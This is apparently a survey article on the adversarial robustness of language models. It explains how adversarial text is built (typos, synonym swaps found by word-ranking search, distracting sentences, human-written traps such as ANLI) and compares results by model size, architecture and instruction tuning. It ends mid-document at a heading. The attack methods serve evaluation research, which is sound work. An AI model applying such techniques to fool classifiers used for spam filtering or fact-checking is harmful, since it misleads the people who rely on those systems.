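# Model size, architecture and instruction tuning as influences on the adversarial robustness of language models

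## Adversarial text, model types and measures of robustness

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. People use language models to sort reviews, filter spam, check claims and answer questions about documents. Adversarial text is text that someone has written or altered to make a language model answer wrongly, while a human reader would still answer correctly. A model's adversarial robustness is the degree to which it still answers correctly on such text. Researchers have studied whether robustness depends on a model's size, its architecture (the layout of the network) or instruction tuning, which is extra training on tasks phrased as instructions.

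### Four ways to alter a sentence

A sentiment classifier can label film reviews as positive or negative. One invented review reads, "The film is a delight from start to finish."

| Alteration | Altered review |
|---|---|
| Typo | The film is a deilght from start to finish. |
| Synonym swap | The film is a joy from start to finish. |
| Irrelevant added sentence | The film is a delight from start to finish. The shop next door sells umbrellas. |
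| Human-written trap | The film is a delight from start to finish, unless you came hoping to be bored. |

Any reader would call all four versions positive. If the model labels the original positive and one of the versions negative, that version has worked as adversarial text.

Programs produce most adversarial typos and synonym swaps. A typical program ranks the input words by their influence on the model's output, then tries replacements for the most influential ones until the label changes. The change to the text can be very small. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a review for which Google's BERT switched its label when "film" became "films".

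Added sentences work by distraction. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) appended sentences to Wikipedia paragraphs used for question answering. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system correctly answered John Elway. When the paragraph also included a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered "Jeff Dean". Jia and Liang call this failure overstability, because the system did not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. The opposite failure is oversensitivity, where a model changes its answer in response to a difference that should not matter, such as a typo or a synonym.

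Human-written adversarial items often rely on negation, numbers or the order of events. For some collections, such as Adversarial NLI (ANLI), people wrote items specifically to defeat an existing model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) gathered all four kinds of alteration into one benchmark, AdvGLUE, in *Adversarial GLUE*. An attacker can also alter only the instruction that accompanies an item ("Is this review positive or negative?"). Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *PromptRobust* that one altered instruction can cause wrong answers to many unaltered items.

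### The correct answer must not change

An adversarial example is valid only if the correct answer, or label, stays the same after the text is altered. Jia and Liang require that a human would still judge the stored answer correct. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the reason, which is that an example no longer serves its purpose if the correct output changes along with the model's output. In that case, a model that correctly follows the altered meaning is marked wrong.

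Preserving a text's label differs from preserving its meaning. The sentence about umbrellas adds to the review's meaning without changing its label. Morris and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to distinguish modern from early modern English. They list four conditions that an attack may have to meet: the text keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, stays close to the original in spelling and does not look altered. Comparing accuracy requires only that the correct label stay the same.

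Automatic attacks fairly often change the label people give a text. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. Participants correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. The paper's headline figure, that people put 28% of adversarial examples in a different class, therefore includes errors people also make on unaltered reviews; the attacks account for about 17 points. This gap varied widely between attacks. For BAE and CLARE, people matched the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than chance, while for four other attacks their accuracy did not differ significantly from that on the originals.

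TextFooler, a widely used synonym attack, was among those four, at 85.9%. Yet judges recruited by Morris and colleagues gave its changes an average rating of 3.28 for preserving meaning, on a scale of 1 to 5, below the proposed minimum of 4. In one case the attack had turned "riveting" into "baffling". The two results are compatible, since a rewritten review can lose much of its meaning and still read as praise. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that only 7% of the attacked texts they saw preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. These figures also measure meaning rather than whether the correct label still applies, and the texts came from a single dataset and almost all from attacks on one model.

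Human checks can remove many flawed adversarial examples, but they leave fewer to test with. Wang and colleagues rejected around 90% of their automatically generated examples, most of them through automatic filters that required, among other things, that an example fool several models. Of the examples that passed the filters, annotators failed to agree on 30–40% and gave a new label to another 20–30%. Stricter rules inside the attack have a similar effect. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits on meaning and grammar, its success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. Much of a model's apparent fragility can therefore result from lenient limits on the attack.

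### Size, architecture and training

A model's size here means its parameter count, the number of trained weights in it. Models in the open OPT family range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Larger and smaller models in one family usually learn from the same text, so size is more or less the only difference between them. Models from different families differ in other ways too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested the Pythia family, which learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Qwen2.5, which learned from 18 trillion. A Pythia model and a Qwen2.5 model of equal size therefore have a sixtyfold difference in training text.

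Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks that build a representation of each token using other tokens in the text. Transformer designs differ in which other tokens they can use.

- An encoder-only model, such as BERT or DeBERTa, reads the whole input in both directions, so each token's representation can draw on the words before and after it. The output is a representation or a label.
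- An encoder-decoder model, such as T5 or BART, reads the input in both directions with one part and writes its output token by token with another. T5 treats every task as turning one text into another, so that it writes out even a sentiment label as a word.
- An autoregressive model, such as GPT, OPT, Llama or Pythia, has only the writing part. It reads and writes left to right, predicting the next token, and each token's representation can draw only on what came before.

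Autoregressive models can also classify text. Either the model writes the label as its next word, or researchers replace its output layer with a small classification layer and train that, as Howe and colleagues did. The second method makes the model behave much like an ordinary classifier, so the choice of method matters when comparing studies of the same design.

Every model here is first pretrained on general text. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further, usually on labelled data for one task, such as thousands of reviews labelled by sentiment. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, each with the desired answer; Flan-T5 is an instruction-tuned T5. This prepares a model for zero-shot use, in which it receives a prompt without solved examples and has not been trained on the task. Some studies add adversarial training as a defence, training the model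 on attacked inputs labelled with their correct answers.

Many chatbots are also trained on human preferences, in a separate step from instruction tuning. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. This training uses judgements of answers the model has already written, whereas in instruction tuning the model learns to reproduce answers supplied in the training data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) report in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* that OpenAI's ChatGPT had both kinds of training, and that OpenAI had not released the technical details. A good score for ChatGPT is therefore not evidence that instruction tuning alone improves robustness.

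### Scores and what they count

Suppose a tester gives a model N inputs, first clean and then attacked. Let C be the number it answers correctly when clean, R the number it answers correctly under attack, and F the number that go from right to wrong. Then:

- clean accuracy = C / N
- robust accuracy = R / N
- attack success rate (ASR) = F / C
- relative performance drop = (C − R) / C

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 clean inputs right. Under attack, it still gets 60 of those 90 right, and the 10 it got wrong stay wrong. Its robust accuracy is 60% and its error rate under attack is 40%. The attack success rate (ASR) is 30 out of 90, or 33%. Accuracy drops by 30 percentage points, a relative drop of 33%. These four different numbers describe the same outcome, and a reader who mistook the 33% for an error rate would think the model more robust than it is.

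The ASR and the relative drop are equal here only because the attack corrected no wrong answers. If it had also corrected five of the ten initial errors, robust accuracy would be 65% and the relative drop 28%, but the ASR would still be 33% because it does not count such gains. The relative drop can even be negative. Zhu and colleagues report an average drop of −0.03 for GPT-4 on one inference task, meaning that it did slightly better with altered instructions than with clean ones.

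A second invented model, weaker on clean text, gets 60 of the 100 inputs right, and 45 of those stay right under attack.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Error under attack | 40% | 55% |
| ASR | 33% | 25% |
| Drop in accuracy | 30 points | 15 points |

Model B is more robust than model A by ASR but less robust by robust accuracy, so A is the better choice for anyone who needs correct answers on attacked text. Published results show the same reversal. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attacked OPT models on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. The model with 2.7 billion parameters had an ASR of 11.0% and a robust accuracy of 79.2%, compared with 12.9% and 82.3% for the model with 1.3 billion. The larger model lost a smaller share of its correct answers but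 started with fewer, since its clean accuracy was 89.0% and the smaller model's was 94.4%.

If no wrong answer becomes right under attack, robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR). A change that only makes a model better at the task will therefore raise robust accuracy without making the model harder to fool. For this reason, Howe and colleagues count only inputs that a model gets right before the attack, since a mistake on any other input might reflect a lack of ability. The ASR isolates the effect of the attack, but it is calculated on a different set of inputs for each model, and a weak model's correct answers may be mostly on the easy ones.

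Names and formulas also vary between papers. Robust accuracy is variously called "adversarial accuracy", "accuracy under attack" and "after-attack accuracy". In the AdvGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues write the ASR as a sum of fractions, one per input, but the denominator is zero whenever the model errs on the clean version, so the formula is best read as the ratio of counts above. The ChatGPT study repeats the formula, but the ASRs it reports are probably plain error rates. ChatGPT's 24.7% on a set of 81 items matches 20 wrong answers out of 81, and its 39.9% on a set of 148 matches 59 out of 148.

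### Fixed test sets and attacks that search

A static benchmark tests every model on the same fixed set of adversarial inputs. An automatic search for such inputs needs a model to search against, called the surrogate model. For AdvGLUE, the surrogates were BERT and its relative RoBERTa. An adaptive attack searches for new adversarial inputs against each model under test. The term comes from work on defences, where *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reserves it for attacks built after a defence is fully specified, by an adversary who exploits knowledge of that defence. The first, looser definition is enough for studies that compare ordinary models.

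Jia and Liang's experiments show how much a model's measured robustness depends on how the attack searches for adversarial text. One system they tested, a BiDAF ensemble, scored 80.0 on clean questions by F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer. Adding one distracting sentence, picked at random from those human checkers had approved and without reference to the model, lowered the score to 46.9. When the attack tried all the approved sentences for each question and kept the most damaging one, the score fell to 34.2. A search over arbitrary ten-word strings, most of them gibberish, lowered it to 2.7. Human readers scored 92.6 on the clean questions and 89.2 with the random sentence, so the added sentences themselves were not confusing. With the most damaging sentence, human readers scored 79.5. Jia and Liang argue that most of this further drop occurred because picking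 the worst of several trials also captures people's ordinary mistakes.

A model's robust accuracy depends on how hard the attacker tries, so any measured value is only an upper limit on its accuracy under a better attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes withstanding non-adaptive attacks as "necessary but not sufficient". Adaptive tests can also miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them, and concluded that nobody can automate such attacks because each needs tuning to its target. Static benchmarks are still attractive for comparing models because they need little compute, people can check every label in advance, and all models face the same items. Their drawback is that the items were chosen to exploit the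 weaknesses of the surrogate models.

### Why size, architecture or tuning might matter

There are reasons to expect each factor to help and reasons to expect it to harm. All of them are hypotheses.

The case for size is capacity. A model with more parameters can store more rare spellings, more synonyms and more ways of saying the same thing, so an altered sentence is less likely to be foreign to it. Larger models also tend to be better at the task itself, which raises robust accuracy even if the ASR stays where it is. Wang and colleagues offer a formal version of the argument in their ChatGPT study, based on a standard result in learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones is at most

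√[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m],

where m is the number of training examples and |H| the number of different functions the model could learn. They suggest that growth in both m and |H| could lower the error. Only growth in m tightens this limit, however; a larger |H| loosens it. The theorem also concerns new inputs from the same source as the training data, whereas an attacker picks inputs precisely because they are unusual. The authors themselves call the analysis informal and allow that it could be wrong.

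Larger models may be less robust because they are more sensitive to wording. A model that detects fine differences in meaning may change its answer when a word is replaced with an odd synonym, while a cruder model would treat the two words as equivalent. Larger models may also learn more patterns that an attacker can exploit. The earlier findings that Howe and colleagues review are mixed. People trying to elicit harmful output found larger models somewhat harder to break, but attacks that fill a long prompt with examples often succeeded more on larger models.

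The main argument about architecture is whether a model reads text in both directions. In "a deilght from start to finish", an encoder can use the words after the typo to work out the misspelt word. An autoregressive model has to represent the typo before those words arrive, although later tokens can still make up for it. But two-way reading also lets a single altered word affect the representation of every other word, whereas in a left-to-right model it affects only the words that follow. A sentence added at the end might instead do more harm to an autoregressive classifier that uses the last token, because it makes its prediction right after reading the distraction.

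Instruction tuning trains a model to follow the task it is given. A model tuned on sentiment questions in dozens of wordings may depend less on any one wording and may still answer the question when irrelevant text surrounds it. But the same training could make the model more sensitive to the exact words of an instruction, and so more vulnerable when someone corrupts the instruction or hides instruction-like text in the input.

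Greater sensitivity to words should hurt performance on typos and synonym swaps, which shouldn't change a model's answer, and help on distractions like the Jeff Dean sentence, where the model has to distinguish between similar wordings. Averaging over both kinds of text could hide these effects because they have opposite signs.

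## GPT-3, FLAN and T0 on Adversarial NLI

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) is a large collection of examples that people wrote to fool language models. Three influential papers from 2020 and 2021 evaluated GPT-3, FLAN and T0 on it, among many other tests. GPT-3 is a very large autoregressive model without instruction tuning, FLAN is an instruction-tuned autoregressive model, and T0 is a much smaller instruction-tuned encoder-decoder model.

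### How people wrote the traps

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair entailment (given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely correct), contradiction (definitely incorrect) or neutral (neither). Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave crowdworkers a short passage as the premise and a target label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a current model would get wrong. After each attempt, the workers saw the model's probability for each label, and they could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Whenever the model erred, two other people judged the pair, and a third broke any tie. The test sets contain only errors that passed this check.

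One premise explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, while ranged weapons act at a distance. The worker wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The correct label is contradiction, but the model predicted entailment. Nearly all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, which may explain the error. One of the three people who checked this pair labeled it neutral. In a sample of 500 pairs per round, a linguist found 3–4% ambiguous or debatable.

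The model that workers had to fool became stronger each time:

- In round 1 it was BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and MNLI, two ordinary inference datasets.
- In round 2 it was a group of RoBERTa models, which had also trained on the data from round 1 and on fact-checking data. The software picked one of them at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.
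- In round 3 it was a stronger RoBERTa group that had also trained on the data from round 2. The premises, until then all from Wikipedia, now also came from news, fiction, speech and how-to articles.

Workers needed 3.4 attempts per premise on average in round 1 and 6.4 in the two later rounds. The three test sets have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 pairs. The three labels are equally common, so random guessing scores about 33%.

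ANLI is therefore a static benchmark with BERT and RoBERTa as its surrogate models. Unlike altered film reviews, its items have no clean originals, so they yield a robust accuracy but no attack success rate. A low score can mean either that the traps worked or that the model is bad at inference. The nearest substitute for clean accuracy is a score on an ordinary dataset such as MNLI. Nie and colleagues' results for RoBERTa show why that comparison is useful.

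| RoBERTa's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| The same, plus fact-checking data and ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| As in the row above, but hypotheses only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |

With ordinary training, RoBERTa did worse than chance in rounds 2 and 3 because workers had kept only the items that fool RoBERTa models. Random guessing would beat it by 11 points in round 3. This is an extreme case of the bias that surrogate models introduce. XLNet, another pretrained transformer, beat RoBERTa in both rounds when they had the same training data, even though RoBERTa did better on MNLI.

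Training on ANLI raised RoBERTa's score by more than 20 points in every round and left its MNLI score almost unchanged. This is weaker evidence of resistance to traps than the stable MNLI score suggests, because a RoBERTa that never saw a premise, in training or in testing, came within three points of the full model in rounds 2 and 3 (bottom row of the table). Nie and colleagues take this to mean that the test sets are too hard for the models of the time, but much of the gain in those rounds could also have come from the workers' habits of phrasing, such as a negation in many contradictions. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 29–33% on ANLI, so habits learned from ordinary datasets do not help, and a model that has never trained on ANLI is unlikely to benefit from this shortcut.

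### GPT-3 and size

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, an autoregressive model with 175 billion parameters, and smaller models of the same design. None of the models was fine-tuned. Each received its task as a text prompt with either no solved examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot).

Every GPT-3 model except the largest scored at about chance on ANLI, even with solved examples in the prompt. The largest scored visibly above chance only with solved examples, and mainly in round 3. RoBERTa, a far smaller model, scored higher in all three rounds after training on ANLI.

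The smaller GPT-3 models' flat scores of about one third are no evidence for or against an effect of size on robustness. A model that cannot do inference from a prompt at all would also score one third, and it would fail just as badly on easy pairs. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma et al., 2021) reports that GPT-3 was much worse zero-shot than few-shot on inference in general, and suggests that this was partly because the prompts were unlike its pretraining text. If so, the smaller models were never good enough at inference for adversarial pairs to make a difference.

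### FLAN and its untuned base

Wei and colleagues started from LaMDA-PT, an autoregressive model with 137 billion parameters. They wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 datasets and tuned the model on the mixture to produce FLAN. To keep the test tasks new, they sorted the datasets into twelve groups by type of task and trained several versions, each without the group used to test it. The version tested on ANLI was trained without any inference datasets. They also left out paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing closely resembles judging whether one follows from the other. They kept the reading comprehension datasets, so this version was still trained to answer questions about a passage.

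Zero-shot FLAN beat few-shot GPT-3 on ANLI by what Wei and colleagues call a large margin, with fewer parameters. But the two models were pretrained differently, so it is better to compare FLAN with LaMDA-PT. Tuning substantially improved performance on three of ten task types, including inference. The inference result combines ANLI with two ordinary datasets, RTE and CB.

FLAN and LaMDA-PT differed in their prompts as well as in tuning. LaMDA-PT received the GPT-3 paper's prompts, because an untuned model handles plain instructions poorly, while FLAN received instructions. Wei and colleagues also ended FLAN's prompts with a list of the permitted answers, because a model that writes freely may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", making the probability of the word itself too low. These choices are sensible for getting the best performance from each model, but part of FLAN's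 lead may come from clearer prompts.

Wei and colleagues also tested how size and tuning interact. They tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters and measured them on inference, closed-book questions and commonsense reasoning, none of which was in the tuning data. Tuning substantially helped the two largest models but made the three smaller ones worse. They suggest that a small model uses up its capacity on the tuning tasks, while a large one has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. The scores are averages over the three task types, with ANLI's three rounds among seven inference sets, so they do not show whether tuning also helps large models and harms small ones on ANLI itself.

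The instructions also mattered. When Wei and colleagues tuned the model on the same tasks without instructions, giving it only inputs and outputs or adding just the dataset's name, it did substantially worse on new tasks. Training on many tasks was therefore not enough, and the model had to learn to connect a task description with the right kind of answer.

### T0 and its untuned base

T0 has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) made it by tuning the encoder-decoder model T5 on tasks phrased as prompts. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, they report that it often outperformed models many times its size.

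T0 scored much higher than untuned T5 on T0's own test collection. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) list both models' averages in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*. T5, after some extra training in ordinary text prediction, averaged 43.2%, barely above the 41.7% expected from guessing. T0 averaged 62.5%. The collection has eleven datasets, and ANLI's rounds appear to count as three of them, since the stated chance level only works out that way. The other eight include RTE and CB, as well as tests of word meaning and of choosing the right ending for a text.

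Like FLAN, T0 had no inference dataset in its tuning mixture, according to the task list from Wang, Roberts and colleagues. But the mixture included two paraphrase datasets, MRPC and QQP, of the kind that FLAN's designers removed. T0 had therefore been trained to compare two sentences and judge them, which is most of what an inference task requires. This made FLAN's zero-shot test on ANLI stricter than T0's.

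T0 and GPT-3 differ in architecture, size, pretraining text, pretraining task and tuning. Any of these differences could explain why T0 does better, so its result does not show that encoder-decoder models are better suited to adversarial tests.

### The same training text for every architecture

Wang, Roberts and colleagues trained their own models to separate these factors. They compared three designs:

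- an autoregressive decoder;
- a prefix decoder, which has the same parts but reads the input in both directions before writing left to right;
- an encoder-decoder model.

They also varied the pretraining task. Besides the usual next-token prediction, they used prefix prediction, in which the model sees the beginning of a text and predicts the rest, and masked prediction, in which it fills in short gaps, as T5 did.

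Every model was pretrained on 168 billion tokens of the same web text, with roughly equal compute, and then tuned on T0's mixture for 13 billion tokens. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoder models had 11 billion, because an encoder-decoder model uses half of its weights on the input and the other half on the output, so it needs about twice as many parameters to do the same amount of computation. The models also learned from different numbers of predictions, since next-token prediction uses every token as a target, prefix prediction about half of them and masked prediction about 18%.

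The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on two test collections that share most of T0's test tasks but use different prompts. The first number is for T0's collection, and the second is for a broader collection of about 30 datasets from EleutherAI, a research group. Guessing would score 41.7% on the first and 32.9% on the second.

| Design | Pretraining task | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
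| Autoregressive decoder | Next token | 42.4 / 44.2 | 51.4 / 50.4 |
| Prefix decoder | Prefix | 41.8 / 43.5 | 54.0 / 48.9 |
| Encoder-decoder | Prefix | 41.7 / 39.9 | 45.8 / 44.2 |
| Autoregressive decoder | Masked | – | 50.3 / 47.1 |
| Prefix decoder | Masked | – | 55.2 / 51.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Masked | – | 60.6 / 51.3 |

Before tuning, the autoregressive decoder performed best and the encoder-decoder worst. Wang, Roberts and colleagues leave out the models with masked pretraining at this stage because they are unsuited to answering prompts without tuning. After tuning, the encoder-decoder with masked pretraining performed best on both collections, by a wide margin on T0's and a very narrow one on the other.

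The pretraining task matters at least as much as the architecture, although these results are often summarised as a reversal between architectures. The encoder-decoder pretrained on prefix prediction ranked last both before and after tuning. On T0's collection, it finished 14.8 points behind an encoder-decoder of the same size, pretrained on the same text, that differed only in its pretraining task.

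The best evidence about reading direction comes from the two decoders with masked pretraining, which share the same size, text and pretraining task. The one that reads its input in both directions scored 4.9 points higher on T0's collection and 3.9 points higher on the other. Adding two-way reading only at the tuning stage, to a model pretrained to read left to right, made no meaningful difference. The encoder-decoder's further lead over the prefix decoder is harder to interpret, because the encoder-decoder has more than twice as many parameters.

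These results can't be applied directly to ANLI because the published tables give only averages, without separate ANLI scores. The tuned encoder-decoder with masked pretraining leads the standard autoregressive model by 9.2 points on T0's collection. If ANLI contributes three of the eleven scores, a lead of about 13 points on each of the other eight datasets would produce that average lead with no difference on ANLI. The study is good evidence about which designs learn to answer new kinds of prompt, but it leaves open whether those designs also handle adversarial examples better.

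### Did tuning teach resistance to traps?

To show that tuning makes a model more robust to adversarial examples, a study would have to hold the model's skill at ordinary inference constant, or at least measure it and show that accuracy on adversarial examples rose by more. RoBERTa's training on ANLI came close to meeting this condition, because its MNLI score barely changed. The instruction-tuning studies don't meet it. Before tuning, T5 and all three of Wang, Roberts and colleagues' models scored at or near chance on a collection made up mostly of data other than ANLI. They could not do ordinary tasks from those prompts either, so they had a great deal to learn from tuning before adversarial examples became relevant.

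Several of FLAN's results also suggest that tuning mainly taught the model to recognize which task a prompt describes. Removing the instructions from the tuning data eliminated much of the benefit. Tuning helped most on tasks that are easily phrased as instructions, such as inference, and helped little on commonsense tasks that amount to finishing a sentence. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved FLAN's scores on every type of task and made them depend less on the choice of template, as one would expect if uncertainty about the task was still reducing its accuracy.

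Neither FLAN's nor T0's tuning mixture contained inference datasets, so the models cannot simply have memorised how such pairs are usually labelled. Nie and colleagues also found that 58% of the ANLI pairs they analysed called for outside knowledge or reasoning from additional facts, so FLAN could hardly have beaten GPT-3 by a large margin just by learning to print one of three words. But GPT-3 may well have had much of the necessary knowledge and been unable to apply it to an unfamiliar prompt. The simplest explanation of FLAN's and T0's gains is that tuning made existing abilities usable. Tuning may also have made the models somewhat more resistant to adversarial examples, but these scores cannot isolate that effect.

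### ANLI scores in 2026

The early results are now of historical interest. Current models, including some without instruction tuning, can do inference from a prompt, and they score high enough on ordinary pairs to make a comparison with ANLI meaningful. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models zero-shot on MNLI and all three rounds of ANLI.

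| Model | MNLI | ANLI, mean of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 71.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 |

The RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on ANLI averages 56.1% on the same test. Seven of the eight newer models beat it or come within a point of it, but only Grok and Qwen answer three quarters of the items correctly. Few of the labels are debatable, so models can still improve. The table does not show the limit of what models can do, because it includes no Claude or Gemini model, its only OpenAI model dates from 2024, and every model except Grok answered without reasoning first. Grok's score also covers only the first 400 items of each task. Researchers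 still use the benchmark for small models, and *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) includes round 2 in its tests.

The two OLMo models give the clearest evidence here about the effect of size. Both are base versions, without a separate instruction-tuning stage, and both were trained on the same data. The larger model scored 10.2 points higher on ANLI but only 0.5 points higher on MNLI. On these figures, more parameters improved performance on adversarial examples but made little difference to ordinary inference, which GPT-3's scores could not have shown.

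How much more size helps on Adversarial NLI than on MNLI depends on the scoring. Language models often favour one label whatever the input, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also report scores that correct for this by subtracting each label's average score before choosing the highest. With the correction, the larger model led by 11.0 points in rounds 1 and 2 and 9.3 in round 3, but its lead on MNLI also grew, to 2.5 points. Although its lead in points was still greater on Adversarial NLI, the larger model removed a little over a fifth of the errors on both datasets, because the smaller model made far fewer errors on MNLI. A comparison of two models is also weak evidence of a trend.

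Size also explains little of the difference between families. Qwen3.8-27B scored 13.6 points above OLMo 3 32B and 19.6 above Muse Glimmer 30B, although all three are similar in size. Part of Muse Glimmer's deficit comes from a preference for one label, which it gave to 63% of unaltered MNLI pairs. Such a preference can still lower a model's score, much as unfamiliar prompts may have lowered GPT-3's.

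A high score is harder to get by shortcuts on ANLI than on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns from the test items and measured how much of its accuracy above chance each system kept. The seven language models that answered directly kept 36–70% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Models can evidently solve much of MNLI, but little of ANLI, without words that a human reader would need.

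ANLI's age is a bigger concern, because its items and labels have been public for years. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the pretraining text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for 13-word strings from the benchmark. They found about 70% of the premises from rounds 1 and 2, which is unsurprising for Wikipedia passages, but only 1–4% of the longer hypotheses. Items whose premises appeared in the pretraining text were no more robust to word removal than the others. No such search is possible for Qwen, GPT-4o and Grok, because their training data are not public. ANLI's training set has more than 160,000 pairs, and RoBERTa gained over 20 points per round from a training mixture that included it. If these models' developers also used it for tuning, the models' scores partly reflect training on similar adversarial items.

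## BERT-type encoders, T5 and GPT-2 at similar sizes

Most of the GPT-3 models could not do ordinary inference from a prompt, so their ANLI scores were a poor measure of how they handle adversarial text. Fine-tuning avoids this problem. BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 all have versions with 100 million to 800 million parameters, small enough for a university group to fine-tune until they do a task well. If the models are competent on clean text and roughly equal in size, any effect of architecture should be easier to see.

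### The making of AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE is an adversarial version of GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. Wang and colleagues started from five GLUE tasks:

- SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.
- MNLI and RTE are inference tasks, with three labels and two labels respectively.
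- QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

They altered items from these tasks with ten automatic methods and added items from four human-written collections, which makes 14 methods in all.

| Kind of alteration | Methods | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words | TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO, CompAttack | 2,546 |
| Rewritten sentences | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | 672 |
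| Added distractions | StressTest, CheckList | 1,013 |
| Human-written items | CheckList, StressTest, ANLI, AdvSQuAD | 747 |

Many alterations are tiny. One attack changed "bubble" to "bybble" in a positive review, and one distraction adds "and true is true" to the end of a hypothesis. StressTest and CheckList appear twice because each supplies both distractions and items that people wrote or built from templates, such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying."

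Wang and colleagues used three surrogate models fine-tuned on GLUE for the word-changing attacks: a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and a group of RoBERTa models. They then filtered the changed and rewritten examples in three steps.

1. An example that fooled one surrogate also had to fool the other two. This step alone removed between 41% and 64% of the successful word changes, depending on the task.
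2. The alteration had to be small. They rejected examples with more than 15% of the words changed, and kept the rewritten sentences that an automatic measure rated closest in meaning to the originals.
3. Five people labelled each remaining example. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original one.

Wang and colleagues did not apply these filters to the distractions and human-written items, about a third of the test set, because they already considered those labels reliable. The test set is not public, so researchers must submit a model to a server to get a score. This makes it harder to train on the answers than with ANLI.

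### Six models with very different scores

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six models on the ordinary GLUE training data and tested them on both versions of the benchmark. They give no parameter counts, so the sizes below are the rounded figures usually quoted. T5 is an encoder-decoder model and the other five are encoder-only.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 340 | 85.8 | 33.7 |
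| ELECTRA-Large | 335 | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5-Large | 770 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 235 | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 400 | 92.7 | 60.9 |

Size does not explain the order of the models' AdvGLUE scores. ALBERT has the fewest parameters and comes second. BERT, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa all have between 335 and 400 million, yet their scores span 27 points. T5 has about twice as many parameters as most of the others but scores lower than two of the encoders. Parameter count is also a poor measure of ALBERT's computation, because the model reuses one set of weights in all its layers and so performs far more computation per weight than BERT.

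Clean accuracy does not explain the AdvGLUE ranking either. ELECTRA has the highest GLUE score but the second-lowest AdvGLUE score. The gap between the two scores ranges from 32 points for DeBERTa to 52 for BERT. Attack success rates cannot be calculated from the table because the GLUE scores are for the full development sets rather than the original versions of the adversarial items.

The scores are weak evidence of how architecture affects robustness, because T5's score falls within the encoders' range and the test included no autoregressive model. Wang and colleagues left large autoregressive models for later work.

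### Pretraining, surrogates and fine-tuning

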